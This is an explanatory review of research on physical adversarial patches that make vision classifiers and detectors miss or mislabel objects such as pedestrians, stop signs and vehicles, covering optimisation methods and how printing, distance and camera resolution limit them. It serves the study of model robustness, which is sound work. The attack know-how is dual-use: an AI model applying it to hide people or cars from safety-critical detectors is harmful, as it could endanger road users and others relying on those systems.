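# Physical adversarial patches and the limits set by printing, resolution and cameras

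## What is a physical adversarial patch, and what lies between the design and the model?

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern that an attacker computes to make a vision model fail when the pattern is in view. The model may be a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. Patches against classifiers usually force a wrong label, while patches against detectors more often hide an object, so that the detector returns no box for a car that is plainly in the picture. A physical patch is a real object, typically a print on paper, vinyl or cloth, that the model sees through a camera. According to *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), it has to survive printing, camera capture, changes of viewpoint, distance and light, and sensor noise.

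An older kind of adversarial example spreads a small change over the whole image. The attacker may alter every pixel, but only up to a fixed limit, written ε. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 8 is hard to notice. With a patch, the attacker leaves most of the image unchanged but can use any colours inside the patch. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced this form of patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They pointed out that many systems run with nobody checking each input, so an attacker may not need to be subtle.

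There is a physical reason for the switch as well. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, perturbed six images with an ε of 8. On screen the classifier got none of them right, but once the group had printed and photographed them it got three right. Large changes stand a better chance of coming through. (Xu and colleagues did later get small perturbations past the printer, by computing them with photographs of real prints in the loop, so the fragility is not absolute.)

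### From the design file to the model

Suppose an attacker designs a patch of 400 by 400 texels (pixels in the design file), prints it 40 centimetres wide and sticks it to a car door. Ten things then affect whether the model produces the output the attacker intended.

1. The design file stores colours in a limited number of steps, so saving it can already round them.
2. The printer swaps each colour for one that its inks can make, and softens the borders between texels.
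3. The surface bends or tilts the pattern, and a glossy one adds highlights.
4. Light brightens, dims or tints the patch, sometimes only half of it.
5. The lens blurs fine detail and distorts shapes near the edge of the frame.
6. The sensor averages the light falling on each pixel, clips what is too bright and adds noise; if the patch is 50 pixels wide in the image, each pixel averages 64 texels.
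7. The image signal processor (ISP), the camera stage that turns raw sensor readings into a finished colour image, alters colour, contrast and sharpness.
8. Compression discards fine detail and can leave blocky artefacts.
9. Resizing to the model's input size merges neighbouring pixels again.
10. The model itself, if it is a detector, examines the pattern inside candidate boxes that rarely sit squarely on the object, which shifts the pattern about.

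Xu and colleagues write most of this as y = f(d(x + δ)), where x + δ is the altered image, d is everything from the printer to the final crop, f is the model and y is its output. Attackers normally find a pattern by following the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each texel. This is difficult here because d includes a printer and a camera, which supply no gradient.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) simulated several of the steps between design and model, one at a time, on 1,000 images carrying small whole-image perturbations. They measured each step's "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks that it undid. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the attacks for two of their three attack methods and fewer than 20 per cent for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid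 far more, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the methods that refine a perturbation over many iterations. These figures may not carry over to patches, which are far bolder, but they suggest that losing detail matters more than a general change of light.

Many tests skip most of the chain by using digital composites, in which the tester pastes the patch into a photograph by computer instead of printing and photographing it. Yuan and Zhang compared composites with photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Overall, the success rates agreed fairly well, with 93.54 per cent consistency. In close views from a steep angle, though, the composites could show high success rates where the physical patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can stay crisp and front-facing in views where a real one would not, because the camera has moved to the side.

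### What the attacker optimises

Since the attacker cannot know the exact view in advance, the usual objective is an average over many views:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\left[\,S\big(A(p, x, t)\big)\,\right]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* is a scene drawn from a collection of images, and *t* is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. *A* applies the transformation and places the patch in the scene, and *S* is the detector's score for the object that the attacker wants to hide. Brown and colleagues instead maximised the log-probability of a chosen label. Because the objective averages over scenes, the finished patch is not specific to one background. Attackers often add penalties to the objective, such as total variation, which favours smooth patterns, and the non-printability score, which penalises colours a printer cannot make.

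*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) introduced averaging over random transformations, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Attackers cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step they sample a few transformations, compute the gradient under each, and move the pattern slightly along the mean gradient.

An invented example shows why it helps to optimise a patch for its average effect over several distances. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever its score passes 0.5, and compare two patterns at 5, 10 and 15 metres. Pattern A gives scores of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.90, a mean of 0.60. Pattern B gives 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, a mean of 0.35. An attacker who optimised at 5 metres alone would choose A, which hides the person only at that distance. Choosing the pattern with the lowest mean score gives B, which is weaker at 5 metres but hides the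 person at all three distances.

Athalye and Sutskever made this comparison with a real photograph of a tabby cat, which they perturbed until a classifier labelled it "oil filter". The ordinary method worked only at the original size. Optimising at five fixed zoom levels produced an image that worked at those five and failed in between. Drawing zoom levels at random from the whole range produced an image that worked throughout it. EOT doesn't guarantee success outside the range the attacker chose, and a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. A patch has no ε to enlarge, so a wider range presumably requires a bigger patch or weakens the effect in any single view.

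### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects the model found without the patch that it misses or mislabels with it. Objects the model missed without the patch are excluded because the attack can't have caused those misses. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) count a vehicle only if the model located it in the clean image with an overlap of at least one half (the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover). If a model located no vehicles in the clean images, they report the ASR as undefined rather than zero.

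Average precision (AP) measures the detector's performance, not the attack's. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real objects it finds, and AP averages precision across recall levels. In a driving simulator, unrestricted patches by Xu and colleagues reduced AP from 43.29 per cent to zero. AP also falls when a patch causes spurious boxes, so it cannot be converted into an ASR.

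Neither number separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering something up. To separate them, the tester needs a size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same position. Subtracting the control's ASR from the patch's gives the net attack success. Suppose a detector finds 100 parked cars. With a patch on each roof it misses 60 of them, an ASR of 60 per cent. With a plain grey square of the same size it misses 50, so covering the roof accounts for most of the misses and the net attack success is 10 percentage points.

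In published results, a control can score almost as high as the patch. Shrestha and colleagues pasted vehicle-roof patches into rendered aerial images and tested several models, including CLIPSeg, which marks out whatever a text prompt names. With the prompt "a parked car", one patch had an ASR of 0.421 and its control 0.370, for a net of 0.051. Against another model, DeepLabv3-R101, the same patch scored 0.768 and its control 0.173, for a net of 0.595.

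Success also depends on whether the attacker could compute the patch on the target model itself (a white-box attack) or had to use other models (a transfer attack). A white-box attack should be easier against a given target, but targets differ considerably in how fragile they are. Shrestha and colleagues computed that patch on SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and its net success against them was 0.127 and 0.017 respectively. Its net success was about 0.6 against DeepLabv3, which was a transfer target.

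### Origins, 2016 to 2018

The first physical experiments used whole images. Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone from roughly straight above, and cropped out each picture for a classifier. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process. Even so, with their simplest method and an ε of 16, the classifier got only 36.4 per cent of the photographed images right, compared with 79.8 per cent for photographs of clean images.

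In the same year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, confined the change to printed eyeglass frames but did not limit its strength there. They stressed that someone facing a face-recognition camera controls only their own appearance, not how the scene becomes a digital image. Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each avoided recognition at least 80 per cent of the time. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Two wearers succeeded in about 88 per cent of attempts and the third in 16 per cent.

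Both experiments used short, fixed distances. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) argued that movement would defeat such attacks. Lu and colleagues printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Under their most effective attack on the YOLO detector, YOLO found the altered signs 45 per cent as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres and 96 per cent as often at 1.5 metres. They reasoned that a car driving towards the sign would therefore read it correctly in most frames, so a majority vote over frames would give the right answer. The evidence was weaker than the title suggests, because YOLO found only 28 per cent of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Lu and colleagues also conceded that their method wasted effort on detector outputs unrelated to the sign.

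Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He conceded part of Lu's point, showing that a zoom of only 1.002 was enough to undo an ordinary adversarial image. He then presented images, made by the method that became EOT, that kept working under random changes of size, angle and position. A later version of the paper with Sutskever added a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. The random transformations used to make the turtle covered any rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but camera distances only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The turtle is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier cat image on distance, which was Lu's actual complaint.

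The cat and the turtle both fooled classifiers, so in October the Illinois group tested detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors on the published images and videos of stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had altered with posters and stickers. The detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The original test had cropped and resized each sign before classifying it. In Lu and colleagues' view, a close crop removes most of the variation in size and angle that a detector has to cope with, as well as any error in where the detector places its boxes.

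By December the group had met its own challenge with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which minimised the average stop-sign score over frames of video and reliably defeated the detector Faster R-CNN on screen. Of three printed designs, only the most heavily altered worked at all well. Against a background of trees, the detector found a bright print of that design in 1 of 35 frames and an ordinary sign in 29 of 35. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 22 of 65 frames and the ordinary one in 20 of 61, so the alteration had no measurable effect there. The ordinary sign was also smaller, so the comparison does not control for size. When Lu and colleagues confined the pattern to a sticker-sized region, it worked occasionally on stop signs and never on faces.

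Brown and colleagues published their patch that same month. They optimised it on five classifiers at once, then tested each patch size by pasting it at random places into 400 images. A picture of a real toaster, used as the control, did poorly. When they printed the patch and put it on a table beside a banana, a classifier that had labelled the scene "banana" with 97 per cent confidence switched to "toaster" with 99 per cent. The print also fooled a phone app that they hadn't used in the design, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label such a patch a toaster and still find everything else. *ShapeShifter* (2018) extended EOT from classifiers to the detector Faster R-CNN, and research on physical attacks regularly targeted detectors from then on.

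### Strength on screen and strength after capture

In early experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the attack that was stronger on screen became the weaker one after printing and photographing. They compared their simple method with one that refines the perturbation step by step towards the least likely label. On screen, at an ε of 16, the refined attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.0 per cent, and the simple one reduced it to 36.3 per cent. After the images were printed and photographed, accuracy rose to 60.0 per cent under the refined attack but stayed at 36.4 per cent under the simple one. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the refined attack's reliance on fine adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing destroyed.

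Stop signs gave similar results. In July, Lu and colleagues computed one of their cruder attacks against a sign classifier, and its coarser pattern did more harm at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. In December, Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of their attacked images and enlarged them again. This undid all ten attacks computed for a single image, but for one design computed across many views, it raised detections only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames.

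None of these patterns was a patch in the strict sense, and the fragile ones were also faint, so some of the apparent benefit of coarseness may come from boldness. A patch is already bold, but its designer still has to choose how freely the pattern can vary within the border, because a freer pattern is stronger on screen but loses more of that strength on the way to the model than a simpler one.

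## How much of a patch's detail survives distance and resizing?

A freely varying pattern loses strength before it reaches the model. How much it loses depends largely on the number of pixels the patch fills in the model's input, which follows from the camera's geometry.

### From metres to pixels

In a pinhole camera, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a small hole to the sensor. The object and its image form two similar triangles that meet at the hole, so the image is to the focal length (the distance from hole to sensor) as the object is to its own distance. With the focal length measured in pixels, this gives

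$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

where *w* is the patch's width in the image in pixels, *f* the focal length in pixels, *W* the patch's real width and *d* its distance from the camera. The formula assumes that the patch faces the camera. A patch turned away by an angle θ narrows by roughly a further factor of cos θ.

For their aerial images, Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera with a frame 1280 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees, which gives it a focal length of about 711 pixels. At 5 metres, a patch 0.3 metres wide, about the size of a T-shirt print, would span 711 × 0.3 / 5, or about 43 pixels. Detectors usually shrink the frame before processing it, and shrinking it from 1280 to 640 pixels would reduce the patch's width to about 21 pixels.

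| Distance | Patch width in the 1280-pixel frame | Patch width after resizing to 640 | Patch surface per pixel after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 43 pixels | 21 pixels | 1.4 cm |
| 10 m | 21 pixels | 11 pixels | 2.8 cm |
| 20 m | 11 pixels | 5 pixels | 5.6 cm |

A higher-resolution camera doesn't necessarily get more of the patch's detail to the model. A camera with a frame 3840 pixels wide and the same field of view has three times the focal length in pixels, so at 10 metres the patch spans 64 pixels instead of 21. But resizing that frame to 640 pixels wide still shrinks the patch to 11. More detail reaches the model only if the lens has a narrower field of view or the system cuts the frame into tiles instead of shrinking it.

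### How many blocks can survive

Now suppose the patch is a grid of plain blocks, alternately light and dark, with *N* blocks along each side. To record a light-dark pair, the camera needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel. The *N* blocks make *N*/2 pairs and therefore need at least *N* pixels, so

$$N \le \frac{r f W}{d}$$

where *r* is the resizing factor, here 0.5. At 10 metres the limit is 10 blocks per side, however many the design file contains.

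Even that is optimistic, because it requires the edges of the blocks to line up with the edges of the pixels. If the grid shifts by half a pixel, every pixel along a row covers half a light block and half a dark one, and the whole row turns grey. With two pixels per block, each block contains at least one whole pixel wherever the grid falls. The T-shirt patch can then carry 10 blocks per side at 5 metres, 5 at 10 metres and 2 at 20 metres.

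Detail beyond the limit usually disappears, because each pixel records the average colour of everything it covers. It can also appear as a false pattern, which is called aliasing. For example, if smooth stripes repeat every 1.25 pixels and the camera reads a single point per pixel, the image shows stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how cameras reduce aliasing. A filter in front of the sensor blurs the light slightly, and each sensor element then averages the light over its own area. Software can bring aliasing back if it shrinks a frame by discarding pixels instead of averaging them.

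Shrestha and colleagues express the same limit in terms of the design file. The number of texels that fall within one image pixel, measured along one side, is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

where *R* is the number of texels across the patch, *g* is the width of surface that one image pixel covers, and *s* is the patch's real width. Their patch had 256 texels across 2.0 metres, and they took *g* to be 0.056 metres, which is what their camera records when it looks straight down from about 40 metres. This gives ρ = 7.17. Each pixel averages about 51 texels, and stripes narrower than about 7 texels vanish. The design file holds 196,608 separate colour values (256 × 256 texels in three colour channels), while the image of the patch holds about 3,800. To stop the optimiser from relying on texture that the camera can't record, Shrestha and colleagues blurred the patch during optimisation by an amount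 that depends on ρ.

### Pixels, detail and coverage

When a patch works less well from further away, three different things may have changed, so "resolution" alone may not explain the drop. The patch may fill fewer pixels, which gives it less influence on the model's calculations even if every block is still distinct. It may have lost fine detail. It may also cover a smaller share of the target, leaving more of the person or car visible. Experiments differ in which of these they change.

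| What the experimenter does | Pixels across the patch | Fine detail | Share of the target covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the camera back | Fewer | Lost | Unchanged |
| Blurs the patch at a fixed size | Unchanged | Lost | Unchanged |
| Prints the same design smaller | Fewer | Lost | Smaller |
| Enlarges the patch by interpolation | More | None added | Larger |

An attacker can respond to lost detail by designing a coarser pattern, but can only increase the patch's coverage by printing it larger.

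### What happens when detail is lost

Blurring a patch without changing its size isolates the loss of detail. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, pasted a patch 70 pixels wide into 1,000 photographs, each 224 pixels square, and measured how often a classifier returned the attacker's chosen label. A light blur, which mixed each pixel only with its immediate neighbours, cut the success rate from 89.4 to 47.8 per cent. The rate fell further for patches that Shao had restricted to a narrow range of brightness to make them less conspicuous. For the most restricted patch, it fell from 74.2 to 10.1 per cent, presumably because that patch had little contrast to lose. Shao varied the patches' position, angle and size during optimisation but not their sharpness, so they were not optimised to withstand blur.

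Resizing can be just as damaging, even when the patch keeps its detail. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pasted a patch into a satellite image, where it disrupted Faster R-CNN's detections. The effect vanished when they shrank the patch to 89.5 per cent of its size, and also when they left the patch alone and shrank the background image by the same factor. They tried several resizing methods and chose the one that weakened the patch least, but they illustrated the result with a single image and gave no success rate.

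Lost detail can't easily explain the case in which only the background shrank, because the patch kept all its pixels. A mismatch in scale is more likely. Faster R-CNN commonly rescales each image to a standard size before processing it, so the patch in the smaller image would have ended up larger than it was designed to be.

Some patches depend on exact position in a similar way. In *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022), a patch optimised only at the centre of the image succeeded 95 per cent of the time there, but about 18 per cent of the time after a shift of as little as one pixel. Varying the position during optimisation raised the success rate at random positions to 72.1 per cent. Part of the fragility in such tests therefore comes from narrow optimisation rather than a limit of the camera. When Hartnett and colleagues varied the scale during optimisation for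 some of their patches, they saw no improvement.

They also faced a much larger mismatch of scale. Each pixel of their satellite images covered 0.3 metres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to an object 48 metres across. They printed it about 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that, and suspected that scale was the main reason their prints failed in a drone trial. The mismatch alone need not make a patch fail, because the model receives only pixels. But the example camera would have to be little more than 5 metres from a 1.2-metre print for the print to fill 160 pixels.

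Compression weakens a patch much less than resizing does, at least when the pattern is bold. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) covered a whole T-shirt with copies of one pattern, each 8 centimetres wide, and filmed one wearer from 2 metres away. The older detector YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89 per cent of frames. Niederhut then compressed or shrank the frames before passing them to the detector.

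| Treatment of the frames | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (1920 × 1080 pixels) | 89% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 83% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 82% |
| JPEG quality 25 | 74% |
| Resized to half width and height | 79% |
| Resized to a quarter width and height | 7% |

The pattern covered the same share of the shirt in every frame, so coverage did not cause the drop from 79 to 7 per cent when the image was halved again to quarter size. Such a steep drop suggests that the attack relied on features of a particular size, which survived the first halving but not the second. A pattern built to survive printing on cloth probably depends less on the fine detail that JPEG removes than Kurakin and colleagues' faint perturbations did.

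### What happens when the patch gets smaller

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured how success varied with patch size. They optimised square patches from 20 to 140 pixels wide to suppress YOLOv3's detection of every object in an image, including objects the patch did not touch, and pasted them into images 416 pixels wide. The control was a plain white patch of the same size. No patch below 60 pixels exceeded a 50 per cent success rate. At 100 pixels, or 5.8 per cent of the image's area, the rate passed 90 per cent, and larger patches added little. These results come from only eight test images. If the example camera's frame is shrunk to 416 pixels wide, a 0.3-metre patch falls below 60 pixels at just over a metre from the camera.

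*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports the same rise in success with patch size in digital tests of a different attack, in which the attacker can only query the model and the patch grows until it works. Against a YOLO detector, 20 to 30 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the time the patch was 40 pixels wide, 45 to 50 per cent by 80 pixels, and 65 to 70 per cent at full size. These figures show no sign of a sharp threshold, so 60 pixels is better read as a feature of one test than as a general minimum.

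For classifiers, the relevant measure is the patch's share of the whole image. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, optimised patches for 100 target labels against the classifier ResNet-50 and tested each on 512 images. Success dropped sharply once a patch was narrower than about 30 per cent of the image's edge. A T-shirt patch would have to be within 0.6 metres of the example camera to span that much of the frame. A patch can take up less of the frame when the target is a detector, because detectors judge each region of the image largely on its own contents. A patch on a distant person can therefore dominate that person's region while occupying a tiny part of the frame.

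Enlarging a patch helps even when it adds no detail. When Shao used interpolation to stretch the most brightness-restricted patch from 70 to 112 pixels, its success rate rose from 74.2 to 88.4 per cent. A patch optimised at the larger size from the start did better than a stretched one, so the extra detail also helped. Size and detail seem to play similar roles in infrared patches. *AdvDyn* (2026) attributes attack strength mainly to size and contrast, with resolution determining how far an attacker can optimise the pattern.

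Niederhut tested whether a patch designed for a small size works best when it is small. He optimised one patch at 30 per cent of the size of the box around a person and another at 20 per cent, then printed each on T-shirts at two sizes.

| Patch | Printed 35 × 25 cm | Printed 25 × 19 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised at 30% of the box | 43% | 22% |
| Optimised at 20% of the box | 0% | 2% |

The patch designed for small sizes was weaker at both sizes, though at the smaller one it still lowered the detector's average confidence to 0.64, compared with 0.83 for a checkerboard control. Niederhut suggests that a very small patch gives the optimiser too weak a signal to follow. Fendley and colleagues had also found that patches optimised at large scales worked better at small scales than patches optimised at small scales did at large ones. They argued that with more pixels, the optimiser depends less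 on any single pixel and settles on shapes that survive shrinking. The T-shirt figures come from a six-second video of one person per shirt, so the difference between 0 and 2 per cent is not meaningful, but the difference between 2 and 22 per cent is hard to dismiss.

### Measurements at increasing distance

Moving the camera back leaves coverage unchanged, so only pixels and detail are lost. Shrestha and colleagues simulated this with SegFormer-B0, a model that labels each pixel of an aerial image. The table lists their success rates for nearly overhead views alongside the patch's width, calculated with the pinhole formula.

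| Altitude | Approximate width of the 2-metre patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 0.036 |

The size-matched control stayed close to zero throughout, so the decline is in the effect of the pattern itself. However, each row rests on only 55 to 68 views from three vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues point to the loss of detail as altitude rises, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. They had already blurred the patch to suit a view from about 40 metres, yet most of the decline occurred below that height, where the remaining detail should have survived. The obvious other candidate is the drop in the number of pixels the patch covers as altitude rises.

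Printed patches also weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that when a printed patch was filmed with a recent phone, the detector's AP recovered from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Detectors normally do worse on distant people, so a recovery this large suggests that the patch was losing its effect quickly.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches made of coarse regions on cut-out figures of people. The patches' effect generally shrank with distance but sometimes jumped up again. The cut-outs also became harder to detect with distance when they carried a random patch or none at all. A missed detection at long range is therefore weak evidence that a patch worked, unless the tester has a control at the same distance.

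Many physical tests don't include distances long enough for these limits to matter. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, with the strongest results at 1 to 1.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, a 0.3-metre patch spans 142 pixels in the example camera. Success at that range is weak evidence that a patch would work on a pedestrian across the street.

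The images used to optimise a patch can also hide the problem. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers usually compute patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide in which people appear large, whereas driving datasets have frames at least 1,200 pixels wide and much smaller pedestrians. Cao and colleagues placed half of the training photographs on a blank canvas 1,920 pixels square, because enlarging the photographs would have enlarged the people too. On the canvas, each person kept the same number of pixels but filled a smaller share of the image.

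Cao and colleagues then pasted the patches into seven driving datasets and counted an image as a success only if at least one pedestrian had no detection box touching them. Average success rose from 35.9 per cent with T-SEA, the earlier method they built on, to 47.7 per cent for patches computed on YOLOv2, and from 40.1 to 44.9 per cent for those computed on YOLOv4. They had also changed the attack's objective, so the canvas doesn't account for all of the gain. The YOLOv2 patch did better on one dataset with frames 1,600 pixels wide (53.4 per cent) than on another with frames about 1,230 pixels wide (37.6 per cent), so success didn't always fall as frames grew. The size of the person within the frame matters more than the size of the frame, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

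### What distance does besides shrinking the patch

Attackers have usually simulated distance by shrinking the patch along with the person. Cheng and colleagues tested this by printing images and photographing them at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres. The error between the shrunken images and the photographs grew with distance, from about 0.11 to 0.16. They traced the gap to haze, blur inside the camera and the filters the camera then applies, such as sharpening and contrast.

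Haze moves every colour towards that of the sky. If *I* is a colour on the patch and *S* the colour of the skylight, the camera receives

$$I_d = I e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where β is larger in dirtier or damper air. The contrast between any two colours therefore shrinks by the factor e^(−βd). In ordinary clear air this is a small effect. With visibility of 10 kilometres, β is about 0.0004 per metre, and 40 metres of air removes less than 2 per cent of the contrast. In mist or heavy smog haze would matter more, but on most days blur and filters probably account for most of the gap. Blur grows in importance with distance because the camera spreads light over a fixed area of the sensor, and that area is a larger part of a smaller image.

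Cheng and colleagues built a simulator of all three effects with only 15 adjustable values, which they fitted to photographs of 45 printed images. Its error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance. When they used it to compute patches, improving a patch at long range made it worse at short range. They conjecture that the two ranges call for different coarse shapes. Only coarse shapes survive at long range, while at short range the model also receives fine texture. They therefore reserved the coarse shapes mainly for distant views and the fine texture for near ones.

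Volunteers held the finished patch, printed on a sheet 72 by 50 centimetres, at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. The attack success rate against the detector YOLOv5, averaged over those distances, was 74 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a random pattern. The average was 22 per cent without the distance simulator and the division between coarse and fine, and 65 per cent with the simulator alone. EOT with stronger random changes of colour and noise could not replace the simulator, because random variation helps only if it resembles what the camera does. When Cheng and colleagues made those changes three and ten times larger in an older method, its average success fell from 22 per cent to 10 and then 8 per cent.

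The patch also kept most of its effect on two other phones, at 68 and 72 per cent. It transferred less well to other detectors, with averages from 26 to 63 per cent on six of them. A version computed on two detectors together reached at least 75 per cent on all five detectors not used to design it, including the newer YOLOv8.

These are the strongest long-range results here, and they show that distance alone does not protect against patches. However, the patch was a large sheet held in front of the body, which covered the same large share of the person at 41 metres as at 3.5. A T-shirt print has less area. Cheng and colleagues could not test much further because beyond about 41 metres the detectors no longer found ordinary pedestrians reliably.

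At very short distances, the edge of the frame may cut off part of the patch. *Robust adversarial patch for object detection using self-similarity* (2026) proposes a pattern that repeats its structure at several scales, so that a close view of one part resembles a distant view of the whole.

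## Does limiting a patch to coarse regions weaken it?

A patch meant for distant views can leave out detail that would be lost at that distance. For visible-light patches, attackers do this by penalising fine detail, filtering it out, or building the patch from either a fixed grid of blocks or regions whose borders can move during optimisation. Each method leaves fewer possible patterns, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether this weakens the patch.

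### Ways to simplify a patch

Total variation (TV) measures how much the colour changes from each texel to the next. Song, Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used this form:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j}|$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is the colour of the texel in row *i* and column *j*. The attacker multiplies TV by a weight, adds it to the detector's score and minimises the sum.

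For example, a camera might record a patch of 4 by 4 texels as 2 by 2 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1.

| Pattern | TV | What the camera records |
|---|---|---|
| Chequerboard of single texels | 24 | Four identical grey pixels |
| Chequerboard of four blocks, each 2 by 2 texels | 8 | Two black pixels and two white |
| Black left half, white right half | 4 | Two black pixels and two white |
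| Plain grey | 0 | Four identical grey pixels |

The fine chequerboard has the highest TV, and none of its pattern reaches the camera. But plain grey has a TV of zero, so putting too much weight on the TV penalty drives the patch towards a single colour. Penalising TV still allows sharp borders, because a row that jumps from black to white (0, 0, 1, 1) has the same TV as one that fades gradually (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1).

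Song and colleagues adopted a total variation (TV) penalty while attacking the detector YOLOv2 with altered stop signs. Their earlier smoothing penalty produced very pixelated patterns, which succeeded less often as the camera moved away. The patterns made with TV worked at longer range.

An attacker can remove fine detail with a low-pass filter, blurring the patch at every optimisation step, as Shrestha and colleagues did. Anything finer than the blur then can't contribute to the attack.

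In a fixed grid, every block has one colour. Dividing a patch of 256 by 256 texels into 16 by 16 blocks reduces the number of colour values from 196,608 to 768. The blocks have sharp edges, but the optimiser can't move those edges. Patches for thermal cameras can have only a few hot and cold blocks. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use blocks for another purpose, erasing some at random during optimisation so that damage to one part of the finished patch does not disable the rest.

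Superpixels are also regions of a single colour, but their borders can move, so the optimiser can adjust the shapes in the pattern as well as their colours.

### Why a restriction can help

In principle, a restriction can only cost strength on screen. Let *S*(*p*) be the detector's average score with patch *p* in the scene, and *C* the set of patches that the restriction allows. Then

$$\min_{p \in C} S(p) \;\ge\; \min_{p} S(p)$$

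because an attacker without the restriction could still choose any patch in *C*. The same is true after capture. If the attacker simulated the printer and camera exactly and then found the best possible patch, no restriction could improve on it.

In practice, simulations are incomplete and optimisers rarely find the best patch. An unrestricted pattern may depend on detail that survives the simulation but not the real camera. Blur weakened Shao's classifier patches far more than a colour shift, which had little effect, and this suggests that the patches relied mostly on fine texture. An unrestricted patch is also harder to optimise because, when it appears small in the scene, many texels merge into one pixel and the gradient carries little information about any one of them. The patch may also fit peculiarities of the training images that other images lack.

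If a coarse patch outperforms a less restricted one in a digital test, either the optimiser found a poor solution for the less restricted patch or that patch overfitted its training images. The camera can't be the reason, because a digital test doesn't photograph the patch.

Researchers had already studied this trade-off in faint, whole-image perturbations, though only on screen. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that a search limited to slowly varying patterns still found perturbations close to the best available, until the limit left too few patterns to choose from. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) examines whether such a search benefits from removing fine detail or merely from having fewer values to set. Removing detail did matter, but the benefit was significant only against models with defences.

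### How much smoothing is best?

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied only the weight on the TV penalty. They placed printable strips on the ground around three sides of a vehicle and attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on overhead images. They measured the average percentage by which the strips lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present. All the tests used digital composites, some with simulated weather.

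| TV weight | Score reduction, normal images | Score reduction, simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 37% |
| 1 | 81% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 72% |
| 4 | 76% | 69% |
| 5.5 | 73% | 67% |
| 20 | 54% | 56% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% |

Moderate smoothing more than doubled the effect on normal images. Since a smoothing penalty can't improve the best score attainable on screen, the optimiser must have ended far from the best patch without it. This may be because each strip had 400 by 25 texels, while the detector's whole input was only 256 pixels wide, so many texels merged into each pixel.

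At a weight of 40 the strips were almost a uniform colour, yet they still lowered the score by 47 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for random strips. Much of the effect apparently requires little pattern. These percentages measure the drop in score, not how often the attack succeeded. A score that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has dropped by a third, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the vehicle.

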